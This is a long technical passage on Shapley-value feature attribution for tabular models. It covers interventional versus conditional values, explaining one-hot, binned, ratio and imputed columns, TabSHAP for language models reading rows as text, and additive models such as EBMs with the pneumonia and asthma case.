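The drawback of intervening is that the model must score unrealistic rows. In the first example, people with an $x_1$ of 2 have an average $x_2$ of 1.8, with a standard deviation of 0.44. Filling in $x_2$ from the whole population gives a negative number half the time, which is more than four standard deviations below that average. This doesn't matter if the model ignores $x_2$, but if it uses both columns, the attributions will include its arbitrary outputs for rows that were almost absent from the training data.

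Engineered columns make this worse. In *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) consider a table whose third column is the product of the first two. If the software fills in the third column independently, its value will be wrong in almost every row the software creates. Zhao and colleagues mention another impossible combination, patients whose systolic blood pressure is below their diastolic pressure.

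Zhao and colleagues also measured how common unrealistic rows are. They trained a classifier to distinguish real rows from artificial ones, and counted a row as unrealistic if its score for being real was below 0.3. By this test, 54% of the rows created by the usual interventional rule were unrealistic for the bike data, and 45% for the census data. Taking the missing values from a single baseline row raised these shares to 67% and 76%. The figures depend on the classifier and the cut-off, but both datasets are ordinary tables with fewer than 20 columns.

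Permutation importance has the same weakness, since shuffling one column also separates it from the columns it is correlated with. *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) argues that the model then has to extrapolate to score the shuffled rows, and that the importance scores depend heavily on how it does so. Linear regression extends the same straight line everywhere, so a column's average score depends only on its weight and its spread. With a tree ensemble or neural network, the score can also depend on how the model extrapolates.

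In *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) tested whether such rows lead to wrong explanations. They generated data with 20 columns. In a normal row, all the values were close to 0 or all were close to 1. In an outlier, the first five columns had the opposite value from the rest. A model detected the outliers with 100% accuracy, and an explanation passed the test if it gave those five columns the five highest attributions. Interventional explanations failed a quarter of the time when the data had very little noise, and two-thirds of the time at the highest noise level. Conditional explanations failed much less often. The interventional rule mixes values from different rows, so explaining one outlier creates new ones. Frye and colleagues could calculate the conditional values from the true distributions because they had generated the data, but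 analysts rarely know those distributions.

Someone can also use unrealistic rows to hide what a model does. Frye and colleagues trained a neural network on census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, then trained it further with a penalty for depending on the sex column. The new model made the same prediction as the old one for 98.5% of people, and the conditional importance of sex stayed about the same, but its interventional importance fell to zero. Kumar and colleagues describe an attack that goes further, in which a model's predictions are discriminatory on real rows but not on the artificial rows that the explanation software creates.

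Sundararajan and Najmi raise the opposite worry about fairness audits. A conditional score can make a model appear to use a column it ignores, while an interventional score can make a model appear to have stopped discriminating when its decisions have hardly changed. An auditor who sees only one of the scores can't rule out the mistake that score can cause.

### The case for staying within realistic data

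Aas and colleagues want the value function to be the best guess at the model's output given what is known about the person, so it should use correlations. Frye and colleagues add that two models that behave identically on all realistic rows should get identical explanations. Conditional values guarantee this, unlike interventional values, as the three models in the second example show.

Conditional values also have a clear meaning when the model's predictions are close to the true probabilities. In that case, $v_{\text{cond}}(S)$ is close to the probability of the outcome given the columns in $S$, so a column gets credit for what its value reveals about the outcome. Frye and colleagues checked this by predicting whether people had used LSD from whether they had used ten other drugs. They trained a separate random forest for each of the 1,024 subsets of the ten columns and calculated how much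 accuracy each column added on average. The results matched the conditional importance scores of a single forest trained on all ten columns.

Interventional scores cannot always be read as shares of a model's accuracy. In a model that classified abalone by age from three lengths and four weights, all closely correlated, one column had a large negative global importance. Read as a share of accuracy, that score would mean that the column made the model worse.

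Supporters of interventional and conditional values have each run experiments that favour their own method, but these don't settle the matter because each side measured accuracy against the definition its method was built to satisfy. Aas and colleagues defined the correct answer as the exact conditional Shapley value. In their simulations with a linear model and normally distributed columns, the standard interventional method was less accurate than every conditional alternative once the correlation exceeded 0.05. Janzing and colleagues also tested linear models, on simulated data and on smartphone sensor data, but defined the correct answer as a column's weight times its distance from the mean. They found that interventional values were more accurate.

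### Why conditional values are hard to estimate

The conditional rule requires the probability of every combination of missing values, for every subset of known columns. But few rows in a table match an applicant on even two or three detailed columns, such as exact income and exact credit score. Sundararajan and Najmi show that if software uses only exact matches and each of the applicant's values is unique in the data, the only match is the applicant. Whichever column is added first then gets all the credit, and averaging over all orders gives every column an equal share.

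Software therefore has to make assumptions. Aas and colleagues offer several methods, including treating the columns as normally distributed and giving more weight to rows that resemble the applicant's. Frye and colleagues train a neural network to predict the model's average output from partial rows. All these methods can go wrong where data are scarce. Zhao and colleagues added a column of pure noise that was usually near 0 but near 10 in one row out of 1,000. For the rare rows, their conditional method gave the noise column a high attribution, even though they trained it on the whole training set.

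Tabular foundation models may make conditional Shapley values easier to estimate, since they can predict from a new set of columns without further training. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) uses them for this purpose.

TreeSHAP has an older, path-dependent version and an interventional version. The path-dependent version replaces an unknown column with the proportions of training rows that took each branch of the tree. Kumar and colleagues classify it as conditional, but it captures only some of the correlation. If a tree splits a column at 10, the software uses only the fact that a known value of 8 is below 10. It also gives zero to columns that the trees never use. In the LSD experiment, its results were closer to the interventional scores. According to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026), recent releases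 use the interventional version by default. Two charts labelled "SHAP" for the same model may therefore measure different things, depending on the software release and settings.

### Whether the purpose settles the choice

Chen and colleagues argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the choice depends on the application, and they support this with three experiments on real data.

The first used health-survey records of 25,535 people to predict death within five years. Chen and colleagues trained a linear model on age, income, blood pressure and waist size, but not body mass index (BMI). BMI's interventional value was zero. When they included BMI among the columns to be explained, its conditional value was not zero, and the other columns became relatively less important. They suggest using this to detect bias, because a model can depend on a sensitive characteristic through other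 columns even when its developers have removed the column for that characteristic.

In the second experiment, they predicted whether borrowers on a lending site would default. They ranked each applicant's columns by attribution and, starting with the highest, replaced up to ten of the values with their column averages. The predicted risk of default fell much faster with the interventional ranking. This is nearly guaranteed in a linear model, because a column's interventional attribution is exactly how much the score changes when its value moves to the average. The experiment shows which entries in the table would change the model's output, but not what an applicant should do, since someone who earns more will probably also save more, changing several columns together.

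The third experiment used the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients. Chen and colleagues chose 40 genes at random and simulated a drug response from them, so they knew the correct answer. They then trained a lasso regression and ranked the genes. Ranking by conditional values found more of the 40 than ranking by interventional values, because conditional values also gave credit to genes correlated with the ones the lasso had kept. But an elastic net, a linear model that spreads weight among correlated columns, also found more of the 40 than the lasso when interventional values were used to rank the genes for both models. The elastic net took seconds to train, while the conditional values took six hours to compute. For scientific discovery, then, changing the model may take less computing time than changing the explanation method.

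Kumar and colleagues reject both value functions as general measures of importance. They object to interventional values because of the unrealistic rows, and to conditional values because the results depend on which columns the analyst decides to list. The lender from the first section shows the problem. Income alone added 20 points, savings alone added 10, and the two together added 40, which gave Shapley values of 25 and 15. Suppose the table now gains an exact copy of the savings column. Under the conditional rule, knowing the copy is the same as knowing savings, so there are three players in place of two:

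$$\phi_{\text{income}} = \tfrac13(20) + \tfrac23(30) \approx 26.7 \qquad\qquad \phi_{\text{savings}} = \phi_{\text{copy}} = \tfrac13(10) + \tfrac16(20) \approx 6.7$$

Income gains credit even though the applicant and the predictions haven't changed. The two savings columns together get 13.3 points, less than the original column got alone. Two auditors could therefore get different scores for a sensitive column if only one of them lists a duplicate of it.

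Chen and colleagues deny that having two methods is a fatal flaw, and their advice tells an analyst which one to calculate for a given purpose. A developer who wants to know what a faulty income entry would do to the score needs the interventional value. A scientist looking for informative genes needs the conditional one, or a model that spreads its weights. But knowing the purpose doesn't solve the copied-column problem, because the analyst must still decide whether savings and its copy count as one thing or two.

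### Causal and asymmetric Shapley values

Causal knowledge can sometimes determine how to divide the credit among correlated columns. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics, 2023) contrasts two approaches. Janzing and colleagues consider only interventions on the model's inputs, while the causal Shapley values of Heskes and colleagues are based on interventions on the real characteristics behind the columns. With the second approach, if education affects income, changing someone's education also changes the income that the model receives as input.

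*Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019) instead changes which orders of arrival count. It uses the conditional rule but includes only orders in which causes come before their effects, so two equally informative columns may get different credit.

The first example shows how much the explanation depends on the causal assumption. The model still returns $x_1$, the correlation is 0.9, and the person's values are (2, 2), as before.

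| Assumed cause of the correlation | Causal Shapley values | Asymmetric Shapley values |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ affects $x_2$ | 2 and 0 | 2 and 0 |
| $x_2$ affects $x_1$ | 1.1 and 0.9 | 0.2 and 1.8 |
| Something outside the table affects both | 2 and 0 | 1.1 and 0.9 |

Suppose $x_1$ is income and $x_2$ is education. If education affects income, the asymmetric method gives education 1.8 of the 2 points, even though the model doesn't use education. That may be the right answer for someone studying inequality, but it would mislead a developer looking for an error in the model. Analysts can use asymmetric values without a complete causal diagram, but the results are very sensitive to how much the analyst claims to know, which Kumar and colleagues consider a significant limitation.

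*cc-Shapley* (2026) uses causal knowledge to measure what a column reveals about the outcome, not the model's prediction, when someone has set the other columns artificially. This helps with suppressors such as the container weight in the previous section. Observing both the gross weight and the container weight reveals the weight of the contents. But if someone sets the gross weight to a chosen number, it no longer contains information about the contents, so the container weight reveals nothing about them either and gets a score of zero.

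### What recent work recommends

Researchers still disagree about which version is standard. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* gives the conditional version that status, while *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* notes that widely used software defaults to the interventional one. Sarpong and Commey think it is usually a mistake to ask which of two conflicting explanations is correct, because the methods satisfy different requirements. They recommend that every report of attributions state its value function and baseline.

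*Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) describes importance methods that rely on unrestricted shuffling as flawed. Cynthia Rudin, one of its authors, had helped define the permutation ratio for any model in 2018. The paper proposes three replacements that reduce or eliminate extrapolation: a conditional form of that ratio, a method that uses knockoffs (artificial columns that imitate the original's correlations with the rest of the table), and a restricted design for plots that build up a column's effect from small local changes.

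Taufiq and colleagues propose ManifoldShap as a compromise. It uses the interventional rule but discards completed rows that fall outside the realistic region, which a classifier can identify. This protects the explanation from a model's arbitrary behaviour on impossible rows, but it doesn't fully restore the Dummy property. In the first example, if $x_2$ is 2, most of the remaining rows have a high $x_1$, so the unused column still gets some credit.

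Realism and clarity can also conflict. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), analysts judged several kinds of Shapley value and rated one variant the clearest even though it fills in each missing column separately, which also breaks the correlations among the missing columns and creates even more impossible rows. Perhaps people find it easier to think about one column at a time. The clarity rating doesn't show whether the explanation is accurate.

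Analysts who report conditional importance for a whole dataset should also report its uncertainty. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* develops confidence intervals for such scores. According to the paper, two existing packages, shapr and xplainfi, estimate conditional scores but don't provide intervals with established guarantees.

### A routine for correlated columns

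An analyst can usually find out whether the choice of value function matters for a particular table without settling the debate.

1. **Measure how well the other columns predict each column.** A table of pairwise correlations isn't enough. If two columns are independent and standard normal, their product has zero correlation with both of them, yet they determine it exactly. Training a flexible model to predict each column from the rest will catch this.
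2. **Check the rows that the software creates.** Read a few dozen of them and look for impossible combinations. A classifier like the one Zhao and colleagues used can then estimate how common they are.
3. **Calculate both kinds of attribution for the same predictions.** Use the same model, the same reference rows and the same list of columns. Both sets of attributions should add up to the prediction minus the average prediction. If the totals differ, there is a problem with the settings or the estimates.
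4. **Compare the two column by column.** Do this for individual rows as well as for the average, since gaps in opposite directions can cancel out.

There is no standard threshold for a large gap, but a gap can reasonably be considered large if it would change what the reader learns, for example by changing the sign of an attribution or moving a column in or out of the top few reasons for a decision. The analyst should first rule out estimation error by repeating the conditional calculation with a second method and checking whether the person has any rare values.

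If the gap remains, the single column is probably the wrong unit of explanation. In the first example, the two methods assign 0.9 of the 2 points to different columns, but both give the pair a total of 2, so an explanation that gives the columns joint credit avoids the disagreement. If the reader needs a score for the single column, the report should give both scores and explain what each means. An auditor who sees an interventional score of 0 and a conditional score of 0.9 for sex would learn that the model doesn't use that column but does use others related to it, and would then need to find out which ones.

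A small gap between the two methods is less informative. In the second example, both methods give attributions of 1 and 1 for the model that computes $x_1 + x_2$, although its columns are exact copies. If training had produced $2x_1$ instead, the interventional scores would have been 2 and 0. So if step 1 shows that other columns predict a column almost perfectly, the analyst should not explain that column on its own, even when the two methods agree.

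## Explaining columns that were encoded, binned or derived

Few models read a table exactly as people recorded it. Software first prepares the data by rescaling numbers, splitting categories into several columns, grouping ages into ranges, calculating ratios and filling gaps. These steps and the model together form a pipeline. If $T$ stands for the preparation and $g$ for the trained model, the prediction for a row $x$ is

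$$f(x) = g(T(x))$$

An analyst can explain $g$ to score the model-ready columns, or explain the whole pipeline $f$ to score the original columns. Both explanations can be faithful, but they describe different functions.

*Pyreal* (Zytek, Wang and colleagues, 2023) adds two more forms that the data can take, and illustrates all four with the location of a block of houses. The original table has a latitude of 37.7 and a longitude of −122.5. The model may read a yes-or-no column for each neighbourhood. The explanation software may need a single column with the value "Oceanview". A home buyer may prefer "Oceanview (San Francisco)".

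Rescaled columns are easy to explain. Amoukou, Salaün and Brunel (2021) prove in *Accurate Shapley Values for explaining tree-based models* that a smooth one-to-one transformation of a column leaves its Shapley value unchanged. If the model reads an income of $50,000 as 0.67, the analyst can print $50,000 next to the Shapley value. The proof assumes that the predictions stay the same. A model retrained on rescaled columns may predict differently, and its Shapley values may then differ too.

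### One-hot columns

One-hot encoding replaces a column of categories with one yes-or-no column per category. With three categories, a person in category A has the values (1, 0, 0) and a person in category B has (0, 1, 0). Every real row has a 1 in exactly one of these columns.

Suppose a model outputs 1 for people in category A and 0 for everyone else. It could do this with the rule "A is 1" or with the rule "B and C are 0", and the two rules agree on every real row. To explain the prediction for a person in A against a baseline in B, the software reveals the columns separately:

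| Columns revealed | Row that the model scores | "A is 1" | "B and C are 0" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 1, 0), category B | 0 | 0 |
| A only | (1, 1, 0), two categories | 1 | 0 |
| B only | (0, 0, 0), no category | 0 | 1 |
| A and B | (1, 0, 0), category A | 1 | 1 |

Column C is 0 for both the person and the baseline, so revealing it changes nothing. The first rule gives all the credit to column A and the second gives it all to column B. This difference comes entirely from the two middle rows, whose combinations of values no person could have.

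Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025) mention a related oddity in *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*. If a medical model has separate columns for "smoker: yes" and "smoker: no", an explanation can credit a patient's low risk both to being a non-smoker and to not being a smoker. They add up the scores of a categorical feature's columns to get its total effect, and Pyreal does the same. This works in the example above, where the total is 1 under either rule.

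Adding up the attributions of a category's columns can fail when the category interacts with another column. Suppose a lender's model gives 12 points to applicants who are in category A and own a home, and the baseline applicant is in category B and rents. If the model checks only column A and the home column, each column gets 6 points. If it also checks that column B is 0, the 12 points are split among three columns, which get 4 each. The category then gets 8 in total and home ownership gets 4, although both models make the same prediction for every applicant. Revealing all the category's columns together gives the category and home ownership 6 points each in both models.

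Filom, Miroshnikov and colleagues (2023), in *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models*, describe adding up the columns' separate Shapley values as "a common misconception". They show that for interventional values, the correct total comes from Owen values, which keep a categorical feature's columns together in every order in which features are added. Amoukou and colleagues reach the same conclusion for conditional values. In their simulations, the sum often had the opposite sign from the feature's true score, and it changed depending on whether the encoding had a column for every category or, as is also common, left one out.

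The simplest remedy is to put the encoding inside the pipeline, so that the explanation software receives one column with one value. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (Patel, 2026) does this for a random forest trained on US census data. The software worked with 12 columns, while the forest used 106. Without this step, occupation alone would have received 15 scores.

Two settings can bring the impossible rows back. LIME switches one-hot columns independently, which creates people with two occupations or none, unless the analyst gives it occupation as a single column marked as categorical. Some SHAP users save time by replacing the reference rows with averages of similar rows. An average of category codes can be a fraction, which Patel's encoder would have turned into a person with no occupation. Even with the right settings, the software can pair an occupation with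 an unlikely age, because these settings don't account for correlations between columns.

Newer models may not need the encoding. *Do Tabular Foundation Models Still Need Feature Engineering?* (2026) compares several versions of two foundation models under different encodings. For the newest version of one of them, scores stayed between 0.755 and 0.762 whether the columns were left alone or the categories were encoded as one-hot columns, numbered codes, frequencies or averages of the outcome. An analyst who sees similarly small differences can choose the form that is easiest to explain.

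### Ratios and components

Suppose a model's risk score is debt divided by income. An applicant has a debt of 20 and an income of 50, in thousands, and the baseline applicant has a debt of 10 and an income of 40. The ratio is 0.40 for the applicant and 0.25 for the baseline, so an explanation of the model-ready column attributes +0.15 to the ratio.

To explain the original columns, the software changes debt and income separately and recalculates the ratio each time. Changing only debt gives 20/40 = 0.50, and changing only income gives 10/50 = 0.20. The Shapley values are

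$$\phi_{\text{debt}} = \tfrac12(0.50 - 0.25) + \tfrac12(0.40 - 0.20) = +0.225$$

$$\phi_{\text{income}} = \tfrac12(0.20 - 0.25) + \tfrac12(0.40 - 0.50) = -0.075$$

They also add up to +0.15, but they reveal that the applicant's higher income partly offset the higher debt.

A loan officer who already thinks in debt-to-income ratios needs the ratio's score of +0.15, and so does a developer checking how the model uses the ratio. The applicant probably needs the separate scores for debt and income, because people know those amounts better than the ratio. An auditor usually needs scores for the original columns too. For example, if income also feeds into a savings rate and a rent burden, explaining the model-ready columns would split income's effect across three scores.

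The applicant can't use these numbers to work out what would happen after paying off half the debt. Doing so would bring the ratio down to 10/50 and lower the score by 0.20 rather than 0.225. Finding the effect of a specific change requires a new prediction.

The choice of level can also determine whether an explanation shows any effect. If the applicant had a debt of 20 and an income of 80, the ratio would equal the baseline's 0.25 and get a score of zero, so the officer would see an ordinary applicant. Through the pipeline, debt would get +0.1875 and income −0.1875, so the applicant would see two large effects that cancel out.

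Before running the software, the analyst has to choose whether to score the ratio or to score debt and income separately, because the ratio's score can't be split afterwards. An applicant with a debt of 16 and an income of 40 also has a ratio of 0.40 and a score of +0.15, but all of that score comes from debt. Pyreal's developers warn that their software may not be able to undo a step that combines columns.

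Explaining through the pipeline is also safer when the model reads debt, income and their ratio as three separate columns. The software recalculates the ratio for each new pair of debt and income values, so it avoids the impossible rows that can result from varying the three columns separately, where the ratio contradicts the other two values.

Principal components are harder to explain than ratios because they have no everyday meaning. Principal component analysis replaces correlated columns with a smaller number of weighted sums. Suppose one component is 0.6 times income plus 0.8 times savings, with both measured in thousands above average, and the model's score equals that component. An applicant whose income is 10 above average and whose savings are 10 below scores −2. The applicant can understand "income +6, savings −8" but not "component 1: −2". In a linear model, each original column's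 contribution is its deviation from the average times its total weight across the components. For other models, the explanation has to be computed through the whole pipeline, including the step that creates the components.

Components are uncorrelated with one another in the training data, but original columns such as income and savings are still correlated. An analyst who explains the original columns therefore still has to choose between interventional and conditional values. Explaining the component itself under a name such as "wealth" avoids that choice, but someone then has to check that the name fits.

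### Binned ages

Binning replaces exact values with ranges. Using 2018 census data, Hwang and colleagues studied how binning affects the importance of age in predicting whether people in Virginia earned more than $50,000. They kept the model fixed in some experiments and retrained it in others.

The fixed-model experiments used gradient-boosted trees trained on exact ages. Each person's age was then replaced with a single value for its age range before SHAP was run. In the illustrated example, which used 12 ranges, the weight of age for one person fell from 0.99 to 0.37 and its rank from first to fifth. The model hadn't changed, and both explanations were consistent with its decision.

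Patel worked out that binning ages before running KernelSHAP, the general-purpose version of SHAP, is exactly equivalent to explaining the unchanged model's prediction for someone of a different age, against reference rows whose ages have also changed. When Patel used three ranges of equal width, everyone younger than 41.3 was assigned an age of 29.2. A 20-year-old and a 41-year-old who were otherwise alike would therefore get identical explanations, even though the model uses their exact ages and may make different predictions for them.

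Patel also measured the usual size of the effect by explaining predictions for 120 people under six ways of binning age. The software samples at random, so Patel compared each change with the change from rerunning it with the same bins. The median change in age's score was between 2.4 and 59 times as large as the rerun change. Predicted classes changed for at most 5.8% of people, and the median overlap in the top three columns was 100%. The fall from first to fifth that Hwang and colleagues reported therefore seems unusually large, although the two studies used different models and data. Binning could mislead readers who compare the sizes of the scores, though those who read only the top three columns may not notice its effect.

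Binning can also make an explanation disagree with the model's decision. In one test by Hwang and colleagues, the attributions added up to the model's original decision for only 88.6% of people when age was divided into two ranges, and for 94.6% when it was divided into seven.

In the other experiments, Hwang and colleagues binned age before training and trained a new model each time. For some people, the rank of age moved as much as 20 positions. The table has eight original columns, so a shift that large is possible only because the ranking lists one-hot columns separately. Where age had been the most important column, it often fell three to five places.

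These changes may be faithful, because a model that receives only ranges can't distinguish between ages within a range and so may rely less on age and more on other columns. Patel also trained a second forest on binned ages, which was almost as accurate as the first. Its explanations differed from the original ones about twice as much as the fixed model's did when Patel binned ages into five ranges. The new model and the new inputs both contribute to that difference, and the experiment can't separate their effects.

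The same caution applies to merged categories. When Hwang and colleagues retrained their model with race reduced to one group versus everyone else, the average score for race fell whichever group they singled out. The lower score may accurately describe how the new model uses that column, but other columns can still carry information about race, so auditors should compare predictions across the original categories. People can also make these choices deliberately to hide a model's reliance on a protected characteristic, so auditors need access to the whole pipeline, not just the model and its prepared data.

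The explanation should therefore use age in the same form as the model does. If the model takes exact ages, the analyst should score exact ages, and can still print "in her thirties" next to the result. If the model takes age ranges, the explanation should show those ranges, so that readers know the model treats 31 and 38 alike. LIME needs a separate check because, by default, it divides numerical columns into quartiles regardless of the model's input format.

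The analyst should also rerun the software several times before attributing a change to binning. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which two SHAP runs on the same model and the same refused loan applicant produced top-three lists with no columns in common.

### Filled-in gaps

Filling in missing values is also part of the pipeline. Suppose an applicant's income is missing and the software fills in the average, 40,000. In a linear model, income then gets an interventional score of zero. Showing this as "income 40,000: 0 points" makes the applicant look like an average earner when their income is unknown, so the explanation should show "income: not recorded" instead.

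Some pipelines add a column that marks whether income was missing. As with one-hot columns, the software should reveal that column together with income, because otherwise it creates rows that mark income as missing but also contain the real figure.

Other pipelines estimate a missing income from occupation. An explanation of the model-ready columns then attributes the effect to income, while an explanation through the pipeline attributes it to occupation, the source of the estimate. The second is better for an applicant who never stated an income. A developer may want both, to see how much the estimate affects the prediction.

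For categorical columns, Patel made "Missing" its own category. This avoids inventing a value and lets the explanation show whether a missing value affected the prediction. Readers may find such an effect strange, as the child welfare screeners did with missing birth dates, but they can see and question it.

### Columns with many distinct values

Encoding also changes how many distinct values a column has, which can affect its score. In *Debiasing SHAP scores in random forests*, Loecher (2023) simulated tables of 120 rows with five columns. One was continuous and the others had 2, 4, 10 and 20 categories. None was related to the outcome, but columns with more distinct values got higher average SHAP importance. In a second simulation, only the two-category column was related to the outcome, but the irrelevant columns still got inflated scores.

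This happens because a column with many values gives a tree more places to split the data, and so more chances to find a pattern that exists only by accident. Loecher added passenger ID to a random forest that predicted who survived the Titanic. For one passenger, the ID had the second-largest effect on the prediction, ahead of the passenger's class. When Loecher shuffled the IDs, the spread of their scores barely changed, which suggests that the forest was fitting noise.

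Each tree in a random forest trains on only part of the data, so Loecher's correction can calculate SHAP scores separately for rows that the trees trained on and rows that they did not. If a column's two sets of scores hardly agree, the method shrinks that column's scores towards zero. Loecher tested it on simulated tables with 50 columns, five of them relevant, and measured how well the scores separated those five from the rest. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, ordinary SHAP got 0.66 and the corrected version 0.89.

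But the original scores do reflect how the model works. As Loecher points out, the forest uses columns with many categories more often, so the high scores are a bias only for someone studying the outcome rather than the model. Shrinking the passenger ID's score would hide a problem from developers, because the model would still use the ID.

### Translating explanations for readers

Pyreal automates much of this work. A developer lists the preparation steps and marks which the model needs and which help readers. Pyreal then runs the explanation and converts the result. Its rules for attributions are simple, but some are exact only under certain conditions.

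| Preparation step | How Pyreal converts the scores | When the result is exact |
|---|---|---|
| Rescaling | Keeps the score | Whenever the rescaling is one-to-one |
| One-hot encoding | Adds up the scores of the category's columns | Not in general, because the category may interact with other columns |
| Dropping columns | Gives dropped columns a score of zero | For interventional values, but not conditional ones |
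| Binning | Uses the score of the person's range | If the model reads the ranges as one column |
| Merging categories | Uses the score of the merged category | If the model reads the merged categories as one column |

Pyreal's converted explanations can mislead readers, and the paper leaves a formal check of them to future work. In one of its examples, the model uses latitude and longitude, and the explanation adds their two scores and labels the total with a neighbourhood. A reader could wrongly conclude that the model scores neighbourhoods, even though two blocks in the same neighbourhood can get different totals.

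The developers tested whether readers benefit by showing 94 people explanations of predictions about house prices and students' grades. Each person saw readable columns for one dataset and model-ready columns for the other. One participant looking at rescaled values asked, "what does -0.58 bedrooms mean?" Among those who didn't work in real estate, people with little data experience rated the readable version 3.06 out of 5 for usefulness and the model-ready version 2.40. People with more data experience rated the model-ready version higher, at 3.01 compared with 2.73.

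In a second study, 20 people saw the two versions side by side. Those with little data experience chose the readable version in 92% of comparisons, and those with more experience chose it in 76%. The experts' preference may therefore depend on whether they see both versions. Both studies measured which explanations people found useful, but neither tested whether the explanations improved their decisions.

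Converting the columns didn't clear up every misunderstanding, and a readable column name doesn't help much if readers don't know what a row represents. Real estate professionals rated the readable house-price explanations only 2.88, compared with 2.72 for the model-ready ones. Some thought each row described one house rather than a whole block, and were puzzled to see 190 bedrooms.

### Rows that a language model reads as text

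Some developers now train language models to make predictions from tables by turning each row into text such as "age:50 workclass:private". The model processes this text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and a single column can span several tokens. The raw inputs are then the tokens, so the column is already a higher-level unit.

Scoring the tokens separately would repeat the one-hot problem. Deleting only the "5" from "age:50" leaves "age:0", so the model would make a prediction for a newborn rather than for someone whose age is missing. *TABSHAP* (Chaudhary, Agarwal and Alladi, 2026) avoids this by removing the column's name and value together. It doesn't fill in a replacement, since a language model can still make a prediction from incomplete text. Leaving the value out avoids impossible combinations of values, but the shortened text may be unlike anything in the model's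 training data.

TabSHAP compares the model's probabilities for each possible answer before and after removing sets of columns. A column gets a high score if the probabilities stay closer to the original when that column is present. TabSHAP then shifts the scores so that the lowest is zero and rescales them to add up to 1. The resulting scores rank the columns but, unlike ordinary Shapley values, don't show whether a column raised or lowered the prediction. Because they always add up to 1, they also can't show that every column had a negligible effect.

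Chaudhary and colleagues tested TabSHAP with an eight-billion-parameter language model on census income and heart disease data. They deleted columns in order of their TabSHAP scores and measured how quickly the model lost confidence in its original answer. Confidence fell faster than when they deleted columns at random or by their importance to a separate gradient-boosted tree model. The test is somewhat biased towards TabSHAP because it removes columns in the same way TabSHAP does. It also covers only one language model and two tables with fewer than 15 columns each.

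The language model and the trees also ranked the census columns differently, with a correlation of about 0.65 between their rankings. The language model gave more weight to columns with meaningful text, such as occupation and education, while the trees relied more on numbers such as hours worked per week. An analyst therefore can't explain a language model's predictions by explaining a tree model trained on the same table.

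## Building a model whose columns can be read one at a time

An analyst who can still choose the model can pick one that handles each column separately, so that the model's own parts serve as the explanation. The column scores then exactly match what the model computes, so LIME and SHAP aren't needed. But when columns are correlated, the training data may not determine what each column's part should look like.

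### A prediction made by adding up curves

A generalized additive model, or GAM, replaces each weight in a linear model with a curve. It looks up every column's value on that column's curve and adds up the heights:

$$g(\mathbb{E}[y]) = \beta_0 + f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) + \dots + f_d(x_d)$$

Here $\beta_0$ is the baseline, $f_j$ is the curve for column $j$, and $g$ converts the prediction to the scale on which the curves add up. For a yes-or-no outcome with probability $p$, that scale is usually the log-odds, $\log(p/(1-p))$. A curve can take any shape, including the U shape of blood pressure risk. But a GAM can't represent an effect that depends on another column, such as a long loan helping poorer applicants and hurting richer ones.

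*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a model of this kind that predicts which pneumonia patients will die. Anyone with the plots can add up a patient's score by hand. The baseline is about −2.2 in log-odds, which is a 10% risk. An age of 86 adds 0.35, and a fever above 41.5 °C adds about 1. If the patient's other curves are all at zero, the total is about −0.85, which is a 30% risk.

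The curves also give the interventional SHAP values. Suppose the analyst shifts every curve so that its average height over the training rows is zero, and uses those rows as the baseline. Revealing column $j$ then changes the interventional value function by $f_j(x_j)$, whichever columns are already known, so the column's Shapley value on the log-odds scale is the height of its curve at $x_j$. Impossible combinations of column values don't affect this result, because each curve depends on only one column. Conditional Shapley values can still differ from the curves when columns are correlated.

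### How explainable boosting machines fit the curves

Statisticians traditionally fitted GAMs with splines, which are smooth curves made of joined pieces. The explainable boosting machine (EBM) uses small decision trees instead. It starts with a flat curve for each column, then trains a tree using only the first column to predict the remaining errors. It adds a small fraction of that tree's output to the first column's curve, does the same for the second column, and keeps cycling through the columns. All the trees for one column add up to a single stepped curve. Repeating the process on resampled data and averaging the results makes the curves more stable and provides error bars.

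Steps can reveal things that splines smooth away. In *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?*, Chang, Tan and colleagues (2020) trained an EBM on intensive-care records and found a sharp drop in risk where a measure of blood oxygen equalled 332. Doctors rarely took this measurement for healthier patients, and someone had filled the gaps with the average, 332. The curve for systolic blood pressure dipped near 175, 200 and 225, probably because doctors treat patients more aggressively above those thresholds. But some steps are artefacts, because the tree-based models still produced a jump at 225 when Chang and colleagues simulated outcomes from a smooth curve.

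### The pneumonia model and the asthma column

In the mid-1990s, a large research project tested ways to predict death from pneumonia, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate. On one dataset they had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a linear model for yes-or-no outcomes. AUC is the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random patient who survived. Another method produced readable rules, including one that patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die.

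The pattern was real because hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and that care worked so well that these patients died less often than others. Without it, their risk would have been much higher. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to admit could therefore have turned away the patients who most needed admission.

The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They knew ways to fix it, such as removing the asthma column, but they worried that the networks might have learned other dangerous patterns that nobody could see. Pregnant women, for example, might also get unusually aggressive care. So the researchers chose logistic regression despite its lower accuracy. It had also given asthma a negative weight, but people could see that weight and change it.

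Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained an additive model on 9,847 patients from the project and tested it on another 4,352. The model used 46 columns and a few terms for pairs of columns. Asthma again lowered the predicted risk. So did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, which the original project had not flagged. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients also get earlier or more aggressive care.

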